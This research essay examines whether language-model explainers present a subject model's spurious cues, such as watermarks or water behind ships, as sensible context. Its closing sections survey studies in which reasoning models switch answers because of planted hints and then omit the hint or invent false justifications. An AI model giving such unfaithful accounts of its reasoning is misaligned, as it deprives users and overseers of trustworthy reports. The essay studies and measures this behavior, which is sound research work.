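# Do automated explainers present a model's spurious features as sensible context?

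## Shortcuts, context and explainers

An automated explainer is a system that describes in words what another model, called the subject model, has learned, or why it gave a particular output. Most explainers today are language models. The subject model may be an image classifier, a credit-scoring system or another language model, and it is usually far too large for anyone to understand by reading its internal numbers. Engineers and auditors use explainers to understand a model and to find out whether something is wrong with it.

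Many models get right answers from cues that have little to do with the task, and a fluent writer can describe almost any such cue as a sensible use of context. For example, a classifier that recognizes ships by the water around them may have a defect, or its behavior may be reasonable. If explainers favor the more charitable description, they will present real defects to users as good judgment, which is arguably worse than giving no explanation.

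### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was showing visitors a horse named Hans that seemed to add fractions, read German and know the calendar. Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof. That September a group of thirteen men examined the performance and found no trickery, and many newspaper readers concluded that the horse could think.

*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes experiments in which investigators asked the horse the same kind of question both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. With numbers on cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when no one did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters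 repeated the problems knowing the sums. He knew when to stop tapping by watching for tiny movements that his questioners made without realizing it.

Visitors to von Osten's courtyard heard that the sensitive horse noticed when a questioner did not know the answer, and lost respect for him. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who led the investigation, wrote in the book's introduction that von Osten attributed the failed trials to emotional tendencies he imagined in the horse. This explanation turned evidence of the defect into further evidence of intelligence. It is a rationalization, which means it describes an error, or reliance on the wrong cue, as if it were appropriate reasoning.

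### The horse classifier

Machine learning researchers use the term "Clever Hans predictor", after the horse, for a model that scores well because it relies on a cue with no meaningful connection to the task. The best-known case also involves horses.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a statistical summary of small image patches to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network. Their average precision on horses in the test was nearly the same, at 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network.

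To see what each classifier relied on, the researchers computed attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score f(x) and works backward through the model. At each step, it divides a unit's score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. This preserves the total, so the pixel scores add up to the output: R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ = f(x). Plotting these scores over the image produces a heatmap.

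The network's heatmaps lit up on the horse and rider, but on some pictures the Fisher vector model's heatmap lit up on a source tag, a small copyright notice in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade. Samek and Müller (2019) explain in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the tags were there because the benchmark's makers had collected pictures automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a watermark.

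Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. The Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse when they removed the tag from a horse photograph, and it did detect one when they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow. Removing the tag from the horse photograph did not change the network's output. These edits matter at least as much as the heatmap because they show that the tag could determine the output, while the heatmap only shows where on the picture the score came from.

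Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also grouped them automatically, with a procedure called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, clusters the similar ones and leaves a person to look at the clusters. For horses it found four strategies:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in portrait-format pictures
- a source tag in landscape-format pictures
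- wooden hurdles and other elements of horseback riding

The tags are clearly spurious. The horse and rider are almost as clearly legitimate, although a strict reader might object that a rider is not a horse. The hurdles are harder to classify. They did predict horses in the benchmark, for the easily understood reason that many of its horse photographs came from jumping competitions.

### When context is a shortcut

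A core feature is a cue that belongs to the thing the model is meant to recognize, such as the horse's head. A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no meaningful connection to the task, such as the copyright tag. A contextual feature is a cue from the surroundings. It may be legitimate or spurious, depending on the task and where people will use the model.

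The hurdle is a contextual feature. It is good evidence of a horse when someone is sorting sports photographs, and it may even help with a horse half hidden behind it. But it is useless to a system that warns drivers about loose horses on the road, where a model that relies on it will miss horses. The model and its heatmaps are the same in both cases.

Attributions can measure how much a model uses the surroundings. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. The Fisher vector model had high ratios for boats and aeroplanes, which it recognized largely by water and sky. The ratio doesn't establish how much context is too much, and researchers have tried several ways to judge that.

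One way to decide whether a feature is spurious is to apply a fixed rule, as *Salient ImageNet* (2021) did. Crowd workers looked at heatmaps for 1,160 pairs of a class and an internal feature, and said whether the highlighted part belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as core if most workers chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose one of the other answers. By this rule, 160 of the pairs were spurious. Workers can apply the rule without knowing anything about deployment, but this is also a weakness, because the rule counts the hurdle as spurious no matter who is using the classifier.

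*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) acknowledges that people use context too, and calls a cue "harmful" only if it is enough to trigger the class when the object is absent. A bird feeder is harmful if it produces the answer "hummingbird" when there is no bird, and so is the tag on the sports car. A hurdle would be harmful if the classifier answered "horse" for an arena with a hurdle but no horse. This seems the more useful test because anyone can run it, though someone still has to judge whether the classifier will ever encounter such images in use.

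The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the most formal treatment. It defines a task as a mapping from input features to a target and marks some of those features as relevant to solving the task as intended. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious, and a model that bases its decisions on one has taken a shortcut. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends largely on what the developers intend. In the survey's running example, a model sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds, and the background is spurious because the developers want the model to classify the bird. If they wanted it to classify the habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious.

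The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that the sampling of the data created. Hurdles do go with horses, and water with ships, but copyright tags go with horses only because of how someone gathered the pictures. This difference probably matters a good deal for explainers. An explainer can justify a cue that has a real connection in the world with a true and reasonable-sounding sentence, but it has no good reason to give for recognizing a horse by a copyright notice.

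Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and sorted them by their objection to the correlation, with some papers fitting several categories. In 44% the objection was that the correlation would not generalize to new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on the statistician's definition, a correlation that is not causal. These standards can conflict on a single cue, such as a hurdle that a classifier uses to recognize a horse. The hurdle is irrelevant to what a horse is, but a human would glance at it too. It generalizes to other competitions but not to fields, and relying on it harms no one unless the classifier is used where missing a horse matters.

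Features also can't always be sorted once and for all. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calls a clean split into spurious and reliable features often unrealistic. In its example, a self-driving car that copies the speed of the cars around it should not follow one through a red light, but a model that always ignores features that are sometimes reliable will also perform badly. Telling when a feature is reliable requires knowledge of the domain. *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* formally defines primary and contextual features, but where the underlying probabilities are unknown it still relies on common-sense knowledge, such as that lighting affects a photograph and solar flares do not.

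Common sense is not always enough to identify a shortcut. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) tested five collections of clinical speech recordings and found that classifiers often did as well on the silent stretches alone as on the full audio. One collection, TORGO, contains recordings of speakers with and without dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. With one set of audio features, the weighted F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.90 on silence alone and 0.87 on the full recordings. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so the difference means little, but silence alone should have scored much lower than full recordings.

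An attribution analysis of the TORGO classifier ranked loudness as the most important feature. Dysarthria affects how loudly people speak, so loudness could be a symptom. But it also depends on the microphone, the recording gain and how far away the speaker sat, and Jouaiti and Ma regard it as a plausible shortcut. After they equalized the volume, the classifier still scored 0.83 using other features. An explainer that received only the first analysis could have written a medically plausible explanation of loudness that few readers would have questioned.

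### Kinds of explainer

In the oldest approach, a program computes an attribution map and a person decides what the bright region means. Clustering the maps, as SpRAy does, reduces the inspection needed, but Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with data in which very few images broke the spurious pattern.

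A narrator uses a language model to turn a list of importance scores, such as those for income, age and postcode in a loan decision, into a paragraph for the applicant or the bank.

Labelers describe individual units inside the subject model. They collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, and a language model writes a short label for it, such as "open water". The unit often comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many units, only a few of which are active at once.

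An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. It takes that activity as input and does not use the examples.

Auditing agents have the broadest scope. An auditing agent is a language model that can use tools to question the subject model, search its training data or run other interpretability methods, and then reports what it found. A language model can also give reasons for its own answer, which makes it both the subject model and the explainer.

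These systems get different instructions, which matters when judging them. An auditing agent is told to find faults, while a labeler only has to state what a unit responds to. A label such as "open water" therefore includes no judgment about whether that response is a fault.

### Four things an explainer can do with a defect

Suppose a shipyard buys a classifier that finds ships in photographs and was trained on pictures of ships at sea. The yard's engineers find that the classifier still outputs "ship" when they paint out the ship and leave the water, but not when they show it a ship in dry dock. For this buyer, the reliance on water is a verified defect. An explainer receives the classifier's attribution maps, which are bright over the water, and a note on what the yard wants the classifier for. It could write any of the following.

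| What the explainer does | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Flags the defect | "The classifier relies on the water and not on the ship. This is a fault, and it will miss ships in dry dock." |
| Describes it without judgment | "The classifier responds mainly to the water in the lower half of the picture." |
| Rationalizes it | "The classifier sensibly takes the surrounding water into account, since ships belong on water." |
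| Misses it | "The classifier recognizes ships by the shape of the hull." |

The rationalization is hard to catch because its facts are right. Ships do belong on water, and the classifier does use the water. But the word "sensibly" is misleading, and to notice that, a reader has to think of a ship in dry dock, with no water around it.

The miss in the table is also a confabulation (a specific claim that is false of the input or the model), because the hull played no real part. Not every miss is a confabulation. For example, "The classifier is very accurate on harbor scenes" leaves out the water but contains no false claim.

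Explanations that describe a feature without judging it are hard to classify. An engineer at the yard would see the problem from such a description at once, but a manager might not, and might even supply the rationalization himself or herself. Researchers should still not score these descriptions as rationalizations. A great many explanations are plain descriptions, so counting them would make rationalization common by definition.

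The shipyard is invented, but the classifier closely resembles real ones. When Lapuschkin and colleagues showed their Fisher vector model a shipwreck on dry land, the heatmap showed strong evidence against "boat", and the model answered "aeroplane". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep a classifier's answer unchanged. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, one such set for "ship" was boat, sausage, wreck and sea. Many of the explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts, and the researchers give water in ship pictures as an example of a spurious concept.

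The study used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to decide which concepts were relevant. It was about vision models and provides no evidence for or against rationalization, but it shows that a language model is already being used to judge what counts as sensible context. If such models accept features as sensible context too readily, the measurements will reflect that bias.

### Three claims and their opposite

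The suspicion about explainers is really three claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for all.

1. Explainers favor coherent stories. Where the evidence fits several accounts, they choose the one in which the subject model's behavior hangs together.
2. This preference turns defects into sensible context, so that the explainer names the faulty cue and presents it as appropriate.
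3. It happens systematically, across many defects and explainers, and not as an occasional error.

Researchers can test an explainer's preference for coherence without any defect, by giving it scrambled attributions and checking whether it still returns a tidy account. To show that the preference disguises defects, they need a subject model with a verified fault, ideally a planted defect, which they trained into the model on purpose. To show that this is systematic, they need many such faults, along with sound features for comparison. A merely careless explainer will call some defects sound and some sound features defective, while one biased toward sensible stories would make the first error disproportionately often.

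Either claim could also be true without the other. An explainer that prefers coherent stories need not hide anything. "The classifier learned to look for a copyright tag because so many horse photographs had one" is a coherent story, and adding the word "fault" would make it a warning. An explainer might also call the water sensible only because nobody told it that the classifier would be used in a dry dock, and a better briefing would fix that.

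Explainers could also make the opposite mistake and raise too many alarms. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) notes that researchers often frame a model's reliance on backgrounds as shortcut learning. Snow behind wolves and grass under cows are stock examples, and language models have presumably absorbed that literature in training. An explainer that had learned to call every background cue spurious would score well on a test that contained only defects, but the shipyard's next supplier might lose a sale over a good classifier. A fair test therefore has to count false alarms as well as the defects an explainer flags.

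A well-founded flag can still be wrong about a particular model. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers and then checks each one by intervention. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, the pipeline identified ten suspected shortcuts. Six held up in both classifiers tested, including a tendency to answer "follows" when the two sentences share many words. Three more held up in only one classifier, so those three flags would have been false alarms for the other.

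## Why an explainer might prefer a sensible story

An explainer often has only examples to work from. For the shipyard's classifier, these are pictures of ships at sea that the classifier labeled "ship". The classifier may recognize ships, perhaps with a little help from the surroundings (the sensible reading), or it may recognize water (the spurious reading). Both readings predict the label "ship" for every picture, so the explainer chooses between them based on its prior beliefs.

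### The arithmetic of ambiguous examples

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes this exact. In terms of odds it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the sensible reading divided by its probability under the spurious one. Suppose the explainer starts at 20 to 1 in favor of the sensible reading. Each picture of a ship at sea has a likelihood ratio of 1, so after n pictures the odds are 20 × 1ⁿ = 20, however large n is.

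A contrast case, an input that separates the cue from the object, shifts the odds far more. Suppose someone shows the classifier a ship in dry dock and it fails to answer "ship". If that failure has a 90% probability under the spurious reading and 2% under the sensible one, it is 45 times as likely under the spurious reading. The odds in favor of the sensible reading fall to 20/45, or about 0.44 to 1, which makes the spurious reading 69% likely. A second, independent failure would raise that to 99%.

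Suppose 200 of 210 features are sound and 10 are spurious, and each feature gets one contrast test. If nine of the spurious features and four of the sound ones fail, 9 of the 13 failures (69%) are real defects. Without the test, an explainer that calls all 210 features sensible is correct for about 95% of them but flags none of the defects, even though its prior matches the true proportions exactly.

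A few contrast cases in the data may not help much either. If one picture in a hundred shows a ship without water, a random sample of 20 pictures has an 82% chance of containing no such picture. Labelers can do worse than random sampling if they look at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, because a ship in dry dock would never be among those inputs for a water unit.

The 20 to 1 is only an illustration, and for well-known shortcuts, such as snow behind wolves, the prior may run the other way.

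So far the argument predicts only that an explainer will miss a spurious feature, not that it will rationalize one, since an explainer that settles on "it recognizes ships" never mentions the water. But suppose attribution maps have shown that the classifier uses the water. The explainer still has to judge whether using the water is appropriate, and pictures of ships at sea don't help, because the classifier gets them right. If the explainer expects an accurate classifier's features to be sound, it will call the water useful context.

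### Demands for a reason and rewards for prediction

An explainer's instructions can add to the problem. A prompt that requires a reason for every feature implies that each feature has a good one. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) asked three language models why an agent had acted as it did, and the models justified wrong actions in 80–95% of cases. Each model saw only 20 cases, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompt presupposed a reason.

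Scoring may also fail to separate a sensible label from the correct one. Developers often judge an explanation by how well it predicts the subject model's behavior on further examples, as the detection and fuzzing scores for feature labels do. If those examples come from the same kind of data, ships and water still appear together. Suppose the labels "ship" and "open water" disagree on 2 of 100 test pictures. If "open water" is right both times, it scores only two points higher, a difference that noise could easily hide. If the labels never disagree, they tie, and the developer has to choose between them some other way, such as by which one reads better.

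A demand for reasons actively favors the sensible reading, whereas this kind of scoring only fails to correct it. An explainer trained on such scores would have little opportunity to learn when that reading is wrong.

### Seeing patterns that are not there

Whether language models really do lean toward accounts in which everything hangs together is an empirical matter. The closest test is a study from October 2026, in which Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, compared nine language models with people. Illusory pattern perception is the tendency to see a meaningful relationship in evidence that does not support one. They define the score as

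E_M(S, r) − E_evid(S, r)

where the first term is the strength of relationship r that a person or model M perceives in evidence S, and the second is the strength that the evidence supports. Nobody can observe the first term directly, so each task measures how far the answer lies from a neutral one.

- **Community:** The subject reads 39 statements about animals from two communities and chooses which one a teammate should come from. The larger community has 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 and 4, so the ratio is the same. The score is ½ minus the share of answers that choose the smaller community.
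- **Investment:** This has the same design, with 16 positive and 8 negative statements about one company and 8 and 4 about another. The subject chooses which stock to buy.
- **Conspiracy belief:** The subject reads two ambiguous scenarios and rates how connected the events are from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain". In one, emails between a boss and a coworker surge the day before the boss refuses the reader a promotion. The score is the average rating minus 4.

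The researchers recruited 100 people for each task and collected 100 answers per task from each model, then dropped a few invalid responses. A dagger marks results that were not significantly different from neutral in the predicted direction.

| | Chose smaller community | Chose smaller company | Average connection rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral answer | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| People | 46%† | 40% | 4.34 |
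| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43%† | 6.24 |
| Llama-8B | 17% | 48%† | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14† |
| Gemma-2-9b | 11% | 66%† | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of the models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

All nine models showed the effect in the community task, and much more strongly than people did. Results in the investment task were less consistent. GPT-5.2 and Llama-8B were close to neutral, and Gemma preferred the smaller company. In the conspiracy task, only the DeepSeek model stayed near "uncertain". Newer models were not clearly better, as GPT-5.2 gave higher connection ratings than any earlier GPT model in the study. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

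The two choice tasks are probably weaker evidence than they appear. Mai and colleagues treat an even split as the right answer because the ratios match. But a cautious statistician might add one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act to each count, a common way of allowing for small samples. The larger community would then come out at 68% good and the smaller at 67%, so the statistician would choose the larger one every time without any illusion.

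A control partly answers this objection. The researchers gave the larger group a slightly lower share of positive statements (67% against 69% in the community task), so the statistician would have switched to the smaller group. Four models still significantly preferred the larger group in seven of eight comparisons. When the groups had equal numbers of statements but clearly different shares, the models mostly chose the group with the higher share, so they can use proportions when quantity doesn't interfere.

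The conspiracy task is closer to an explainer's work because the models rate how far one event accounts for another. But some suspicion seems reasonable in this task. In the second scenario, the families of three rival construction-company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and all three companies later raise their prices. The four models tested also responded to evidence. Their average ratings fell to between 2.55 and 2.67 when the order of events counted against a connection.

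A task with an undisputed right answer would be better. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) takes one from psychology, the contingency judgment task. In this task, the outcome can be equally likely with or without the supposed cause, and when it is, the data support no causal link.

At most, this study supports the claim that language models favor coherent stories. It involved no subject model, feature or defect, and seeing a link between two events differs from labeling a feature, so it shows neither rationalization nor a miss. The coherent stories were also not always charitable. In the promotion scenario, the DeepSeek model attributed hostile intent to neutral behavior in about a fifth of its explanations. An explainer with the same habit might invent a defect instead of excusing one.

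### Explaining past the exceptions

Psychologists have found that asking people to explain can make them overgeneralize. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had a unique color, a feature related to climate (such as heavy insulation) and three irrelevant features. For half the participants, the climate feature predicted the category perfectly. For the others, two vehicles broke that pattern, and only color predicted the category every time.

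After each guess, the participants saw the correct category. Some then had to explain aloud why the vehicle might belong to it, while others said whatever they were thinking. Explaining did no harm when the pattern had no exceptions, but when it had some, 52% of the explainers failed to sort all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud.

In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Again, explaining led to more errors when the patterns were unreliable. The increase was significant only for the exceptions, and the explainers still made those extra errors in the fifth and last round. Although the prompts asked about one individual at a time, people apparently looked for a general rule.

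The exceptions in these experiments are contrast cases, like the ship in dry dock. The arithmetic above assumed that an explainer gives such cases their full weight, but people seem not to when they are explaining. Williams and Lombrozo (2013) also found evidence that explaining leads people to use what they already know to judge how far a pattern extends. But Williams and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out the harm, and they note that ignoring exceptions can help when the data are noisy.

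Language models can show a similar effect. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave the vehicle task to three models, with and without step-by-step reasoning before each answer. Reasoning raised the average number of rounds needed from 2.9 to 12.5 for GPT-4o, from 2.3 to 6.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 2.4 to 5.5 for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o tended to get stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score the imperfect rule alone would give. The comparison with people is loose because the models reasoned before answering, while the people explained after seeing the right answer. All three models are also now old.

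Explaining can also lead people to a better rule. Kon and Lombrozo, in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, showed people eight imaginary creatures, some of which ate flies and some crabs. An obvious rule, that land creatures eat flies and water creatures eat crabs, fitted six, while a subtler rule about whether the snout pointed up or down fitted all eight. People asked to explain were more likely to find the snout rule than people who wrote down their thoughts, although the result was only borderline in a second, smaller experiment.

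This is quite close to the shipyard's problem, because the background is usually a reliable cue and a body part always is. Explainers seem to prefer a simple rule without exceptions. If their examples include the ship in dry dock, "the classifier recognizes water" fits them all and "the classifier recognizes ships" does not, so the same preference could favor the right answer.

### Explainers that expect defects or can run tests

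The argument depends on the explainer's prior and its evidence, and the best reply is that developers can change both. They can change the prior by telling the explainer to expect defects, or the evidence by letting it run contrast tests.

Suppose the instructions make the explainer start at even odds between the spurious and sensible readings. A single failure in dry dock then makes the spurious reading 98% likely, instead of 69%. But the pictures of ships at sea are no more informative than before. An explainer that starts at 2 to 1 for the spurious reading and sees no contrast case would flag all 210 features in the earlier example, so it would miss no defects but would wrongly flag the 200 sound features.

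Instructions affect the answers. When Mai and colleagues reminded three open models to consider alternative explanations and weigh the evidence on both sides, connection ratings in the conspiracy task fell by 17–26%. Two of the three models' average ratings ended up below "uncertain". The community task was harder to fix. Llama-8B still chose the larger community 75% of the time, even after a reminder that told it to compare only proportions and spelled out the calculation.

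Contrast tests are the better remedy because they can distinguish sound features from spurious ones. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) asked researchers to state their explanations as clear hypotheses that a test could prove wrong. For example, "the classifier recognizes ships" becomes such a hypothesis when it includes a prediction about how the classifier will label ships on dry land.

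An explainer that can run tests still has to choose useful ones, and language models often don't. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted a classic experiment in which a player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes more triples and learns whether each one fits. In all eleven setups, the models proposed more triples that fit their current guess at the rule than triples that didn't. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) found, over 1,200 rule-discovery games, that models which mostly ran confirming tests were much more likely to fail.

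Prompting helped at least some models here too. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two techniques developed for people, one of which was to propose a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. With these techniques, the six models that reason at length before answering discovered the rule 56% of the time on average, up from 42%. One of the techniques made three of the other five models worse.

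A test that fits the explainer's guess can still be informative. If the guess is "ships", a ship in dry dock is an excellent test, because a classifier that detects ships should respond to it and one that detects water should not. Another ship at sea also fits the guess, but it doesn't help the explainer choose between the two readings, because both classifiers should respond to it.

Even an explainer with good evidence may reach the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judge the work of AI agents and can use tools to check it. A single false note from a supposed authority overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, even though the judge had collected decisive evidence. In some cases the judge checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. An explainer could plausibly defer in the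 same way if its briefing describes the classifier as already approved. If the briefing leads it to expect defects, it might err in the other direction.

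## How language models account for their own cue-driven answers

Researchers can check a language model's stated reasons for an answer against a known cause. They ask a question with and without a cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer when the cue is present, the cue probably caused the switch, and the stated reasons should mention it. These reasons are usually a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

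Suppose a prompt adds that a professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches from B to C. It might write any of the following:

- "I chose C because of the professor, which is not a sound reason." This flags the cue.
- "The professor is an expert, so C is very likely right." This is a rationalization if the cue is spurious.
- "C follows from the conservation of energy." This puts a false reason in place of the cue.
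- "C." This is silence.

The false reason and the bare "C" both omit the cue, but the false reason also makes a wrong answer look well reasoned. Most studies record only whether an explanation mentions the cue, so they can't distinguish explanations that flag the cue as a problem from those that justify using it, or false reasons from missing explanations.

### The first experiments

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of hard reasoning problems. One cue was ordering the options so that the right answer in every worked example was A, and another was suggesting an answer in the prompt. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The team reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

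Instead of mentioning the cue, the models produced detailed arguments for the wrong answers, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which reviews this research. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, accordingly classifies the result as fabrication and lists omission separately. So although the 1 in 426 figure counts mentions of the cue, the explanations largely gave false reasons.

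*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* also describes a case in which researchers observed a model constructing a false justification. The prompt posed a trigonometry problem and added that the answer was 4. Researchers analyzed the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backward from the hint, producing the intermediate value 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Someone who read only the written steps would have taken 0.8 for the result of a calculation.

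In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of cue to two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The rates depended on the cue. When the prompt offered an answer obtained through unauthorized access, Claude mentioned this 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity probably doesn't explain the omissions. These percentages measure only whether the model mentioned the cue, not what it wrote instead.

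### Twelve open-weight models

The broadest measurement from 2026 is by Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who put 498 multiple-choice questions to twelve reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a cue as influential only if the answer changed and the new answer was the one the cue pointed to. The measure is then

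mention rate = switches in which the chain of thought acknowledges the cue ÷ all switches to the cue's answer

Young scored the chains of thought in two ways. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The second used a keyword search to accept any chain of thought that named the cue, and a vote by three other language models to decide the rest. The table covers the five cues that consist of added text.

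| What the prompt claimed | Switches | Mention rate (Claude) | Mention rate (keywords and vote) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
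| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude's judgment, the twelve models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size predicted very little about its score. The newest models date from early 2026, so current ones may score differently.

DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 74.8% in Young's and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. These figures are not good evidence of progress since 2025, because Young's cues were more explicit, the judge's standard was broader, and the version of the model may also have changed.

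The result for the professor cue depends heavily on the scoring. Nearly every chain of thought named the professor, but Claude classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. In many of the others, the model presumably mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds, so a reader would not learn that the cue had decided the answer.

A high mention rate also doesn't imply a high flagging rate. Young's measure counts "The professor is an expert, so C is very likely right" as a success. Whether that statement is a rationalization depends on whether the cue is spurious, and an expert's opinion is ordinarily good evidence. Option order is a much clearer example of a spurious cue, because it can't be defended as a reason for an answer. Young tested this cue by moving the wrong answer to position A, but it produced only 186 switches.

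Another problem, which those 186 switches suggest, is that some models may have changed their answers by chance. If about as many of the 650 switches in the earlier-conversation condition were unrelated to the cue, they would make up more than a quarter of the total. An accurate chain of thought would not mention the cue in those cases, so the true disclosure rate in that condition could be noticeably higher than 35.5%.

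### What reaches the visible answer

Users often read only the final answer, not the chain of thought before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) used the same data and searched the two texts separately for keywords related to the cue. The keywords appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with keywords in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers.

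This again counts how often the models didn't mention the cue, and the count is rough because the keywords included "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which a long chain of thought can easily contain for other reasons. The prompt also told the models to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them, so an answer that omits the cue is less informative than it could be, but not necessarily misleading.

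Young cites a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful hints less than 2% of the time. This asymmetry is probably more worrying than the previous one for anyone looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut in a classifier that scores well acts as a helpful hint on most of the available data. If explainers behave similarly, they would be least likely to mention a shortcut while it keeps giving right answers.

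### Separating silence from false reasons

To tell silence from a false reason, researchers have to look at what the model offers in place of the cue. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) sets out a scheme for doing this. The researchers insert a thought into a model's reasoning that leads it to leave out something it would normally include, such as Einstein from a list. They then ask the model why, and sort the reply into one of three categories:

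- **Disclosure:** the reply attributes the omission to the inserted thought.
- **Fabricated explanation:** the reply gives a specific cause that contradicts both the inserted thought and the model's usual behavior.
- **Evasive response:** the reply stays vague and names no cause.

A response is evasive if it doesn't mention the cue, and fabricated if it gives a false reason. The second condition for fabrication is a useful safeguard. If a model normally includes Einstein, its claim that it never considers physicists must be false, whatever went on inside the model.

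Researchers can detect false reasons without inserting a cue by looking for contradictions, since at least one of two contradictory justifications must be wrong. *From Hallucination to Scheming* summarizes a study by Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), which found that models that leaned toward "yes" or "no" wrote contradictory justifications for their answers to realistic questions.

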